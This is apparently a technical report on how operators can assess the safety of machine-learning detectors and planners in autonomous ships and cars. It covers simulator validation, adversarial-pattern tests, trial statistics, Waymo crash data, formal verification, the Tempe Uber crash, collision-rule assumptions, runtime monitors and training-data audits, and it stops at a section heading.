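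*TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes covering 936 hours. The planner crashed about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the correct positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test could not show whether the system would miss a pedestrian. A complete system might do worse.

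The crash rate also depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves. If simulated drivers cut in more often than real ones, the rate will be too high. An engineer can still learn from each crash, so a simulator may help find faults even if it can't accurately estimate how often they occur.

Testers establish a simulator's credibility by reproducing real runs in it and comparing the outcomes. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, list five properties to assess: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Accuracy is the easiest for an operator to check. The operator could record 30 real approaches to a small boat, let the supplier tune the simulator on 20 of them and withhold the other 10 for the comparison.

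For a detector, the useful measure would be the distance at first detection rather than how realistic the images look. If the real detector first marks the boat at 600 metres at dusk and the simulated one at 900 metres, the simulator makes detection too easy at dusk. Good agreement in calm daylight would not show that the simulator is accurate in rain, so the testers have to repeat the comparison for each condition in which they want to rely on simulation.

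### Trying patterns designed to mislead

An adversarial pattern is a pattern designed to make a network fail. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign that a person could still easily read. In every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car, the network misclassified it as the sign the researchers had chosen.

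A tester finds such a pattern by repeatedly adjusting a candidate in the direction that most increases the network's error, while simulating different distances and angles so that the printed version still works. This is easiest with access to the network's parameters, which the supplier has and the operator usually lacks. The operator can ask the supplier or an independent laboratory to design the pattern, then film the printed result with its own cameras. Patterns made for other networks sometimes work too, but if one fails to fool the detector, that is only weak evidence that a pattern designed for that detector would also fail.

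The effort worth putting into tests for deliberate attacks depends on who might attack. A robotaxi in a city centre is an easy target for pranksters, while a coastal cargo ship is less likely to encounter a kayak covered in a pattern designed to fool its vision system. Advertising on buses and sails could cause similar problems by accident, and is easy to include in tests.

### Running trials with the installed system

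Trials are the operator's best chance to test the product it has received. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report on a joint project of the EU's aviation safety agency and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software. They note that a network usually runs in service on a different platform from the one its developers used, and they consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after the transfer. Their development process therefore checks the network twice, first on held-out test data after training and again on the hardware and software it will use in operation. A shipping company could ask for both sets of results.

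In its own trials, the company could send out a kayak with a satellite tracker and steer past it at dusk from different directions, without telling the officer on watch when to expect it. The tracker records the kayak's true position, so the company can count the misses. It should also record the software version and camera settings, since a result for one version may not hold for the next.

### How many clean trials are enough

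Suppose that each trial fails with probability p and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

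p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean encounters, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A ship that meets 20 small craft a day and fails to detect 1% of them in time would have one such failure every five days on average. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 clean encounters.

One failure in the 300 trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%. If the supplier then corrects the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different detector. The formula holds only if the trials represent the conditions in service. Three hundred runs past one kayak in a calm week would share the same light, water and boat, so they would support a much weaker conclusion than 300 runs spread over a year.

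### Counting miles on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND. They asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive without causing a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than a US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so the answer would be similar today.

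In 2016 Kalra and Paddock used the figure to argue that road testing alone could not establish safety before deployment. The robotaxi company Waymo has since recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. That almost matches their total, but the total applies only if there are no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in a category of serious injury or worse, and states that it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths alone.

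Less severe crashes are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. The independent study in the table is by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

| Source and outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or worse | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 |
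| Waymo, any reported injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury | About 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. Automated vehicle companies had to report very minor contacts, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To make the records comparable, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo vehicles, giving them a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

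Waymo instead increases the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These choices have a large effect on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human injury rate at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS researchers put it at 1.27 for a wider urban area and a different period. Across all the cities, though, the reduction in injury crashes is just over 80% in both analyses.

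Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes. A quirk of one data source is unlikely to explain all of these results.

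### What the comparison with human drivers supports

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has had fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on surface streets in the cities where it operates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying the cars are safer "on a limited scale". The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo also could not adjust the human benchmark for time of day.

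Smaller groups of crashes give less certain results. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but that finding rests on two Waymo crashes. They also recorded three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's rate was a third of the human rate or three times it. After driving more miles, Waymo now reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by type, from 97% for single-vehicle crashes to 48% for rear-end crashes.

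About half of the Waymo vehicles in the institute's crash sample were empty, which reduces the number of people who can get hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the ADS regulations. As Teoh and colleagues point out, a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a system safe. A system with a low average crash rate can still have a defect serious enough for a recall.

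An operator should be most cautious about new software. Waymo's figures combine all of its releases. Suppose a new release has driven 5 million miles. At the fleet's average rate it would have had three or four injury crashes, and if it were twice as dangerous it would have had about seven. Chance could easily produce either number, so the operator would need simulation and targeted tests to find out whether the new release was less safe.

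Smaller operators face the same problem with all their data. If ten driverless buses each drove 40,000 miles a year, or 400,000 miles in total, they would have an average of 1.6 crashes a year at the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. There would be a 20% chance of none, so a year without a crash would show very little about their safety. The operator could learn more from frequent events such as late detections and hard braking, provided it can show that they are related to crashes.

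Waymo's results do not apply to other suppliers either. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, a former competitor, because only Waymo published the mileage they needed. An operator that buys vehicles from a company without published mileage can compare the types of crash, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does, but the proportion of each type does not show how often crashes happen.

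### Proving that a small change cannot alter the answer

Tests check only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input in a defined set. Local robustness is the property researchers most often try to prove. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if it makes the same decision for every input whose values each differ from those of x₀ by no more than a margin ε. For an image, the values are pixel brightnesses.

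A toy detector with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. It reports a craft when this score is above zero:

score = 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂)

The function max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero, and many neural networks consist largely of such functions and weighted sums. At the point (0.6, 0.2) the score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the detector reports a craft. To find out whether a change of up to 0.1 in each input could alter that, we can follow the lowest and highest possible values through the calculation:

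- x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the first term lies between 0.4 and 1.2.
- The second term, max(0, x₂), lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
- The score lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

The score can't reach zero, so the detector is locally robust at this point for ε = 0.1. With a margin of 0.15, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.15. The point (0.45, 0.35) is within that margin and has exactly this score, since 2 × 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.15. This counterexample shows that the detector is not robust for ε = 0.15. The method proves robustness for any margin below 0.12.

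In larger networks, interval bounds are often too wide to give an answer. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and a network subtracts it from itself. The result is always zero, but the interval method treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Verification tools therefore track how quantities depend on each other. They also divide a difficult case into smaller ones and bound each separately, a method called branch and bound. The number of cases can grow very quickly, so the tool may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

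### What verification tools can now do

An annual competition measures progress on such proofs. For each problem, a tool is given a network and a property, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems (Ladner and colleagues, 2026).

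The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. These results do not predict how well a tool would do on a commercial detector, because researchers chose the problems for the competition, and some are entirely artificial.

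Verification tools make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen in the main track gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of proof is harder to check. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that other software can verify. Until then, an operator that receives a proof from a supplier should ask whether a second tool reached the same result.

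Several of the problems come from aviation. The best known is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's state. There are ten properties to prove. Collins Aerospace, an avionics firm, contributed networks that estimate a mechanical part's remaining life from sensor readings. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within a given range when the readings are within given ranges.

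Proof suits these networks because their inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write the requirement in numbers. The planning and engine-monitoring components on a ship may suit it for the same reason. Writing such a requirement for a camera image is much harder, since no single pixel corresponds to a kayak.

The 2026 competition included an object detector, a simplified version of the widely used YOLO design. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than a ship's camera produces, and its network is much smaller than the original's. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. Such a proof would not rule out false alarms elsewhere in the image.

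Training a network so that its robustness can be proved can also reduce its accuracy. For one set of image classifiers in the competition, the developers trained networks to withstand changes of 2 or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. One network trained for 2 steps classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, and the developers could prove the result robust for 66.0% of images. For the same design trained for 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. An operator would be unlikely to accept a detector that made many more mistakes in good weather in exchange for a guarantee about tiny changes.

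### Why proofs about pixels do not cover fog

Fog changes an image far more than these proofs allow. In a simple model, it replaces part of the light from each object with a uniform grey. If half the light gets through and the fog has a brightness of 200, a dark hull with a brightness of 50 appears at 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 125, a change of 75 steps. The traffic-sign problems in the competition cover changes of up to 15 steps.

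Raising ε to 75 would not help. If the sea around the hull has a brightness of 120, the permitted set would include an image in which hull and sea are both at 100 and the boat has disappeared, so no detector should report a craft in every image in the set. Fog changes all the pixels together according to their distance from the camera, while the definition of local robustness lets each pixel change independently.

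Researchers can instead describe a change with a few numbers and use a second network, called a generative model, to turn those numbers into images. They then prove that a property holds for every image the generative model can produce from a given range of numbers. Ladner and colleagues include such a problem for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Another problem uses handwritten digits that a generative model has slanted. A similar proof for fog would apply to real fog only to the extent that the artificial fog resembled it, so testers would have to compare the two, as they do for a simulator.

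The permitted changes can also be tiny. A set of problems for indoor robots covers camera movements such as a shift of 0.00001 metres forward or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a ship's mast moves much further than that, even in harbour.

An alternative is to leave the network unproved and limit what it can do. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by aircraft manufacturers, the US aviation regulator, NASA and others, examined monitors that check a learned component during operation and intervene when its behaviour exceeds set limits. It concluded that a simple monitor could maintain safety if it detected and stopped such behaviour quickly enough. On an autonomous ship, a monitor with fixed rules could reject a planned course that passes too close to a charted rock, and engineers could verify those rules by conventional methods. The monitor would help less with a kayak that the camera system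 missed, unless radar or another independent source detected the kayak.

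## How can an operator find and question the modelling assumptions?

A robustness test varies only what the testers think of varying. An operator could steer past a kayak 300 times, in every kind of weather, without learning what the detector does when a kayak turns across the bow, because the testers assumed it would hold its course. Suppliers write down some of their modelling assumptions, but the operator has to look for others in the list of objects a detector can identify, in an alarm threshold or in a simulator's traffic.

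### Six kinds of assumption

A detector can normally label objects only with the classes its developers chose before training. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the example of a heavy metal object in the middle of a lane, which a car's detector could mistake for trash. A ship's detector with classes for motorboats, yachts and kayaks might have none for a swimmer towing a float.

Developers also decide what counts as an error and how much each error matters. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that recognizes a road sign but puts it in the wrong place. If the sign applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, the car might stop on the main carriageway. A score based only on whether signs were recognized would still count the detection as a success. At sea, if a supplier counts a kayak as found whenever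 a box appears around it, a detection at 50 metres scores the same as one at 800 metres.

Planning software depends on assumptions about how others will behave, for instance that pedestrians use crossings or that a ship obliged to give way will do so. It also depends on the quality of its sensor data. A car's planner may rely on correct alignment of the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a ship's planner may rely on radar positions being accurate to within a few metres.

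Suppliers often rely on a second sensor to catch what the first one misses, which works best if the two fail independently. Suppose a ship's camera misses 1% of craft in calm water and 10% in rough water, its radar misses 5% and 50%, and one encounter in ten happens in rough water. Even if the sensors fail independently within each sea state, both miss 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.50, or about 0.55%, of craft. That is three times the 0.18% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates of 1.9% and 9.5%, because waves hide small craft from both sensors. Heavy spray can similarly affect a car's camera and lidar together.

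The sixth assumption is that conditions in service match the data, with no serious distribution shift. A bus company in a snowy city or the operator of a ship on a fishing ground cannot assume this.

### The assumptions behind the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 107 metres away. It could have stopped in less than half that distance, but the software kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of her path.

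| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
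| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software had a class for pedestrians but never applied it to her. The design worked only if an object kept one class for long enough. An operator could have exposed this assumption by asking how the car handles an object whose class keeps changing, and then having people push a bicycle, a pram and a shopping trolley across a test track.

Each time the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. An engineer could have learned from the design documents, without a test drive, which measurements the software keeps when it reclassifies an object.

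The software also wasn't designed to assume that people might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Someone needed to ask what paths it could predict for a person far from a crossing. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The staff supervising them said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings, but the software's assumption that people would cross at crosswalks was not corrected.

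When the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the supervisor in the driver's seat to step in. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay without alerting her. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, while her phone streamed a television show. After the delay, the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. An operator should have asked what would happen if the hazard was real and the supervisor did not react.

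Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it was a layer of protection that did not depend on Uber's predictions.

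Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. The NTSB also criticized Uber's safety culture and its weak oversight of supervisors, so the design was not the only cause. Uber later removed the braking delay, kept each object's history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, but the engineers already knew which situation it had to handle.

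### Ships that do not give way

Collision-avoidance software for ships can contain a similar assumption about the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). When two powered ships meet on crossing courses, the rules make one the give-way vessel, which must take early and substantial action to keep clear. The other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) explains an exception in Rule 17, which allows the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre once it is apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting, and requires it to do so when the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision by itself.

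*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) describes software that steers simulated ships and omits this exception. The developers left out the last-minute manoeuvre because it is unnecessary if all ships obey the other rules. The software follows written rules and is not learned, but a learned planner could rest on the same assumption. In 2,000 dangerous encounters between two ships that both used the software, there were no collisions recorded. In 2,000 more, the other ship did not react, and the collision rate was 2.8% for a container ship and 4.1% for a tanker. In every collision, the ship using the software was the stand-on vessel.

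The developers chose encounters in which a collision was likely, so those rates do not predict how often collisions would happen in service. They also ran 49 encounters reconstructed from real traffic off the United States and had no collisions, but that only puts the collision rate below about 6%.

Real ships depart from the rules often enough to matter. *Incorporating Probabilistic Mutual Interactions in Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation* (Ishii and Tamaru, 2026) analyses a week of position reports from ships at least 80 metres long off eastern Japan. In a head-on meeting, both ships should turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. The paper's model puts the chance that they pass starboard to starboard instead at 34% when the predicted collision point lies dead ahead, and at 60% when it lies 0.2 nautical miles to starboard. Some crews may have agreed on the manoeuvre by radio,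 which position reports do not show. The study also excludes smaller vessels, so an operator worried about yachts and fishing boats would have to record its own encounters.

In the port of Rotterdam, about 14% of overtaking ships took no evasive action although they were required to give way, according to *Ship behavior during encounters in ports and waterways based on AIS data*. Some may already have had enough room. Human crews can also misjudge each other. CHIRP, a British confidential incident-reporting programme, describes a ferry that passed only 70 metres from a large motor yacht, possibly because the ferry's crew expected the yacht to give way.

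The wording of the rules adds to the difficulty, because they were written for people and many provisions are ambiguous (*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, 2025). *Reliability of maritime collision avoidance systems algorithms in the implementation of COLREGs* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Rodrigues-Tome and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 855 papers on collision avoidance. Only 464 attempted to implement the rules, and no algorithm complied fully with the key ones. Commercial products may do better than published research, but a supplier that calls its planner "COLREG-compliant" still needs to list the rules the planner covers.

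Automated searches for failures can leave out the same cases. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes a search for situations in which a planner breaks the rules, but it focuses on three rules under which the planner's own ship must give way. Such a search would not test what the planner does when its ship is the stand-on vessel and the other ship fails to turn, however long it ran. An operator should therefore ask at what point the software stops waiting for the other ship to act, and have the supplier demonstrate this with a ship that never reacts.

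### Tracing unsafe actions back to assumptions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that starts from control actions, such as braking, turning or sounding an alarm, and not from parts that might break. For the small-craft detector, the operator and supplier would work through four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a collision with a small craft, and the hazard is a ship holding a course towards one.
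2. Draw the control structure. The detector alerts the officer, the officer controls the rudder and engine, and the camera, radar and lookout report what happens next.
3. Consider how each control action could be unsafe. It could be absent when needed, present when harmful, too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, including cases in which every part works but the software or the officer has a false picture of the situation.

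An alarm can stop too soon if the system is built on the assumption that a craft the camera cannot see has gone. For example, when a kayak drops behind a wave for three seconds, its detection box disappears, the alarm stops and the officer concludes that the kayak has passed.

STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on who takes part. A watch officer who knows the route may think of the wave before a software engineer does. Ishii and Tamaru observe that existing work combining STPA with the ODD is conceptual and does not model how another ship reacts, so the team still needs simulation or trials to test what it finds.

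### Breaking an assumption on purpose

An engineer can test an assumption by expressing it as a number and making that number worse, with everything else fixed, until the system no longer performs acceptably. The engineer can then compare that limit with the real equipment.

Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, tested the effect of sensor quality by adding random errors to the other ship's position and running each situation 1,000 times at each level of error. With perfect data, their simulated ship passed a crossing ship at an average of 358 metres. When the position error had a standard deviation of 8 metres or more, the average fell to about 330 metres. In head-on meetings it fell less, from 374 to about 365 metres. The ship also made more large course changes, which can confuse other crews.

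An operator could use the same method to decide how accurate its radar must be, but should look at the closest passes as well as the average. The simulations used a simplified planner in calm, open water, and other ships' failure to follow the rules was left to future work. Each run therefore relaxed one assumption but kept several others.

Comparing a complicated model with a simpler one can show whether the complicated one performs well enough to justify being harder to understand. The engineer fits both to the same data, measures them on the same held-out examples and examines the cases where they disagree. Ishii and Tamaru compared a small neural network with a weighted sum of six measurements for predicting on which side two ships would pass. The network was right 91.0% of the time and the weighted sum 90.6%, so they kept the weighted sum. An officer can read its weights and dispute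 them, for example the one that makes the model more likely to predict a port-to-port passing for larger ships.

Always predicting a port-to-port pass would have been right 64% of the time, so both models learned something useful. But the data contained a reading every 30 seconds and was split at random, so readings from one encounter probably ended up in both the training and test sets. Both scores may therefore be too high.

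A weighted sum of a few measurements can't detect a kayak in a photograph, but engineers can check later stages, such as path prediction, against simple models. In the Tempe case, they could have compared the predicted paths with a straight line through the object's recent positions, regardless of how the system classified it. Large differences in ordinary recordings would have led them to discover that the system was discarding the object's position history.

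### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor, which checks a component during operation, can do more than enforce fixed limits. It can also warn that an input is unfamiliar and the output may be unreliable. One common design measures how far the current input lies from familiar ones. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested such a monitor on a car's lidar detector. It summarizes the detector's internal signals for each frame as a list e of 3,200 numbers. It then finds the 50 most similar lists, e₁ to e₅₀, among training frames in which the detector missed nothing, and calculates

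u(e) = (1/50) × Σ ‖e − eᵢ‖²

where ‖e − eᵢ‖ is the distance between two lists. If u(e) exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

This monitor caught 66% of the frames in which the detector missed a road user ahead, but it also raised an alarm on 50.5% of the frames without a miss. The best monitor, a small neural network that looks at several frames in sequence, did somewhat better. It gave false alarms on 24% of the good frames when set to catch half the bad ones, and on 76% when set to catch 95%.

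Misses occurred in about 15% of the test frames. At that rate, the stricter setting would produce about 145 correct alarms and 640 false ones per 1,000 frames, and a supervisor would soon ignore them. The detector's own confidence was even less useful, predicting misses worse than guessing would. The researchers think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and the detector detects at least one of them with high confidence.

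These results come from one lidar detector on one set of driving scenes, and a monitor for a ship's camera might do better or worse. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a supporting signal that takes little computation, not as proof of safety. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, since a detector can handle a strange boat correctly and miss an ordinary one.

Monitors of this type need access to the detector's internal signals, which an operator may not have. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes an alternative for software that predicts movement. This method compares each predicted path with the path the vehicle actually took and looks for a lasting rise in the error. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the warning. The method also cannot reveal that the detector missed a kayak,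 because there is no predicted path to compare.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that checking for unfamiliar inputs is only one part of monitoring. A system also needs checks on its sensor data, its data flow, and the model's delays and outputs.

### A register for the small-craft detector

Paterson and colleagues point out that the argument in a safety case holds only while its stated assumptions hold. Engineers' diagrams of such arguments have a separate symbol for assumptions. Each entry in an assumption register states an assumption in a form that could turn out to be false, names an owner who is responsible for checking it and has the power to act, and sets a test. The entry also specifies, before anyone runs the test, which result would stop the system's use.

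Five entries for the detector in the invented example might read as follows. The operator would stage the approaches with unoccupied or remotely controlled craft.

| Assumption | Owner | Test | Result that stops use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's classes cover the craft on this route | Supplier's product manager | 20 approaches each to a paddleboard, a swimmer's float and a low wooden boat | No alarm by 600 metres in two or more of any 20 |
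| An alarm at 600 metres leaves the officer enough time | Operator's training manager | 20 unannounced alarms at night, with other work to do | Any response slower than 20 seconds |
| The camera's height matches the supplier's tests | Operator's technical manager | 20 approaches with the ship empty and 20 with it fully loaded | First detection closer than 600 metres in two or more of either 20 |
| Radar finds the craft that the camera misses | Supplier's safety engineer | 50 approaches in rough water, with separate records for each sensor | Both sensors miss the craft in two or more |
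| Small craft hold their course | Supplier's safety engineer | 20 approaches in which the craft stops, turns back or crosses ahead | Any alarm that ends while the craft is still in danger |

The 20-second limit shows how a test can contain a hidden assumption. At 10 knots the ship covers 600 metres in 117 seconds. If it needs 70 seconds to turn clear, the officer has 47 seconds to respond, assuming the kayak is stationary. If the kayak is moving towards the ship at 3 knots, the two meet after 90 seconds and the officer has only 20 seconds.

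If any of these results occurs, the operator should switch the alarm off until the owner has resolved the problem, so that no officer relies on it. These tests can disprove an assumption, but passing them gives it little support, because twenty approaches without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

A register may omit the assumption that causes the next accident, because it contains only those that someone thought of. A long register could even do harm if managers assumed from its length that it was complete.

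Somebody often already knows of situations in which a modelling assumption fails. Uber's supervisors had met people crossing outside crosswalks, and a ferry crew probably knows which yacht club's members don't give way. Interviewing such people costs little. An operator can also add protection that works whichever assumption fails, such as a lower speed at night or an emergency brake with its own sensors. Random searches in a simulator can reveal a failure before anyone has identified its cause, but only if it involves objects and behaviour that the simulator contains.

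The International Transport Forum recommends formal procedures, like those in aviation, for all companies to learn from each other's safety incidents. It regards this as a way to improve safety despite uncertainty about how systems will fail. Learning from accidents may mean that people are hurt first, so near misses are a better source.

An operator can also use near misses to make a rough estimate of how much the register still lacks. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose an operator traces 40 near misses to 12 different false assumptions, six of which caused only one near miss each. The estimated chance that the next near miss will come from a false assumption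 not among those 12 is 6/40, or 15%. The estimate does not indicate how serious that near miss would be, and a new route or software version would make it out of date. But an estimate that high would be a good reason to keep a human lookout on the bridge.

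## How can an operator check the training data?

A supplier can document every modelling assumption and still train its detector on the wrong images. Five questions determine whether the training data is suitable. The operator can look for each answer in the supplier's documents and then test it.

| Question | Check on paper | Technical check | What the technical check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the data cover the ODD? | Counts of images and of separate voyages or drives in each condition | Sort a random sample by condition and compare it with the operator's own logs | A sample of the data |
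| Are the labels correct? | Labelling instructions, and how often labellers disagreed | Relabel a random sample | A sample of the data |
| Is the test data separate from the training data? | The rule the supplier used to split them | Search for near-duplicates, or test on new images | Image fingerprints, or only the model if the images are new |
| Did the supplier obtain it lawfully? | Licences, origin and privacy assessments | Search a sample for readable faces and number plates | A sample of the data |
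| Could someone have tampered with it? | Access logs and a fingerprint of each version | Search for planted triggers | The data, or the model and preferably its parameters |

Suppliers often refuse to share images because they regard them as trade secrets, so the last column will decide which checks are possible.

### Reading the supplier's data records

Bureau Veritas' NI692 guidelines ask the supplier and the operator to document where each dataset came from, what rights they have to it and why they chose it. The record should also give the data's size, age, earlier processing, likely biases, storage location and retention period. Experts in the field should label the data, with cross-checks where practical, and no training example should appear in another set.

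A complete record can still describe unsuitable data. According to the sample record in NI692, the 50,000 ship and obstacle images were chosen because they suit ship detection in "high-resolution optical remote sensing images". Those are pictures taken from above, usually by satellite, and a network trained on them may not recognize a ship seen from a mast. The record also lists ship-tracking data under an open licence for non-commercial use, which would be a problem in a product for sale. Bureau Veritas offers the record only to illustrate the format, but an operator that checked only for empty fields would have accepted both entries.

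A datasheet can also fill out the record. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets" in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic parts. A datasheet records why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses to avoid. The entries are free text, so a datasheet is useful for finding out what the collectors left out, but it is hard to score.

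The ISO/IEC 5259 standards are more formal. Part 2 defines measures of data quality, including balance, diversity and representativeness. Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality, Part 4 describes a process that includes labelling, and Part 5 covers governance by senior management. Users must set the acceptable values themselves, so an operator should write its own into the contract, such as a maximum share of wrong labels in night-time data. The operator could not learn that share from a certificate for the supplier's process. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 makes such checks part of a wider safety argument.

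### Gaps in images of the sea

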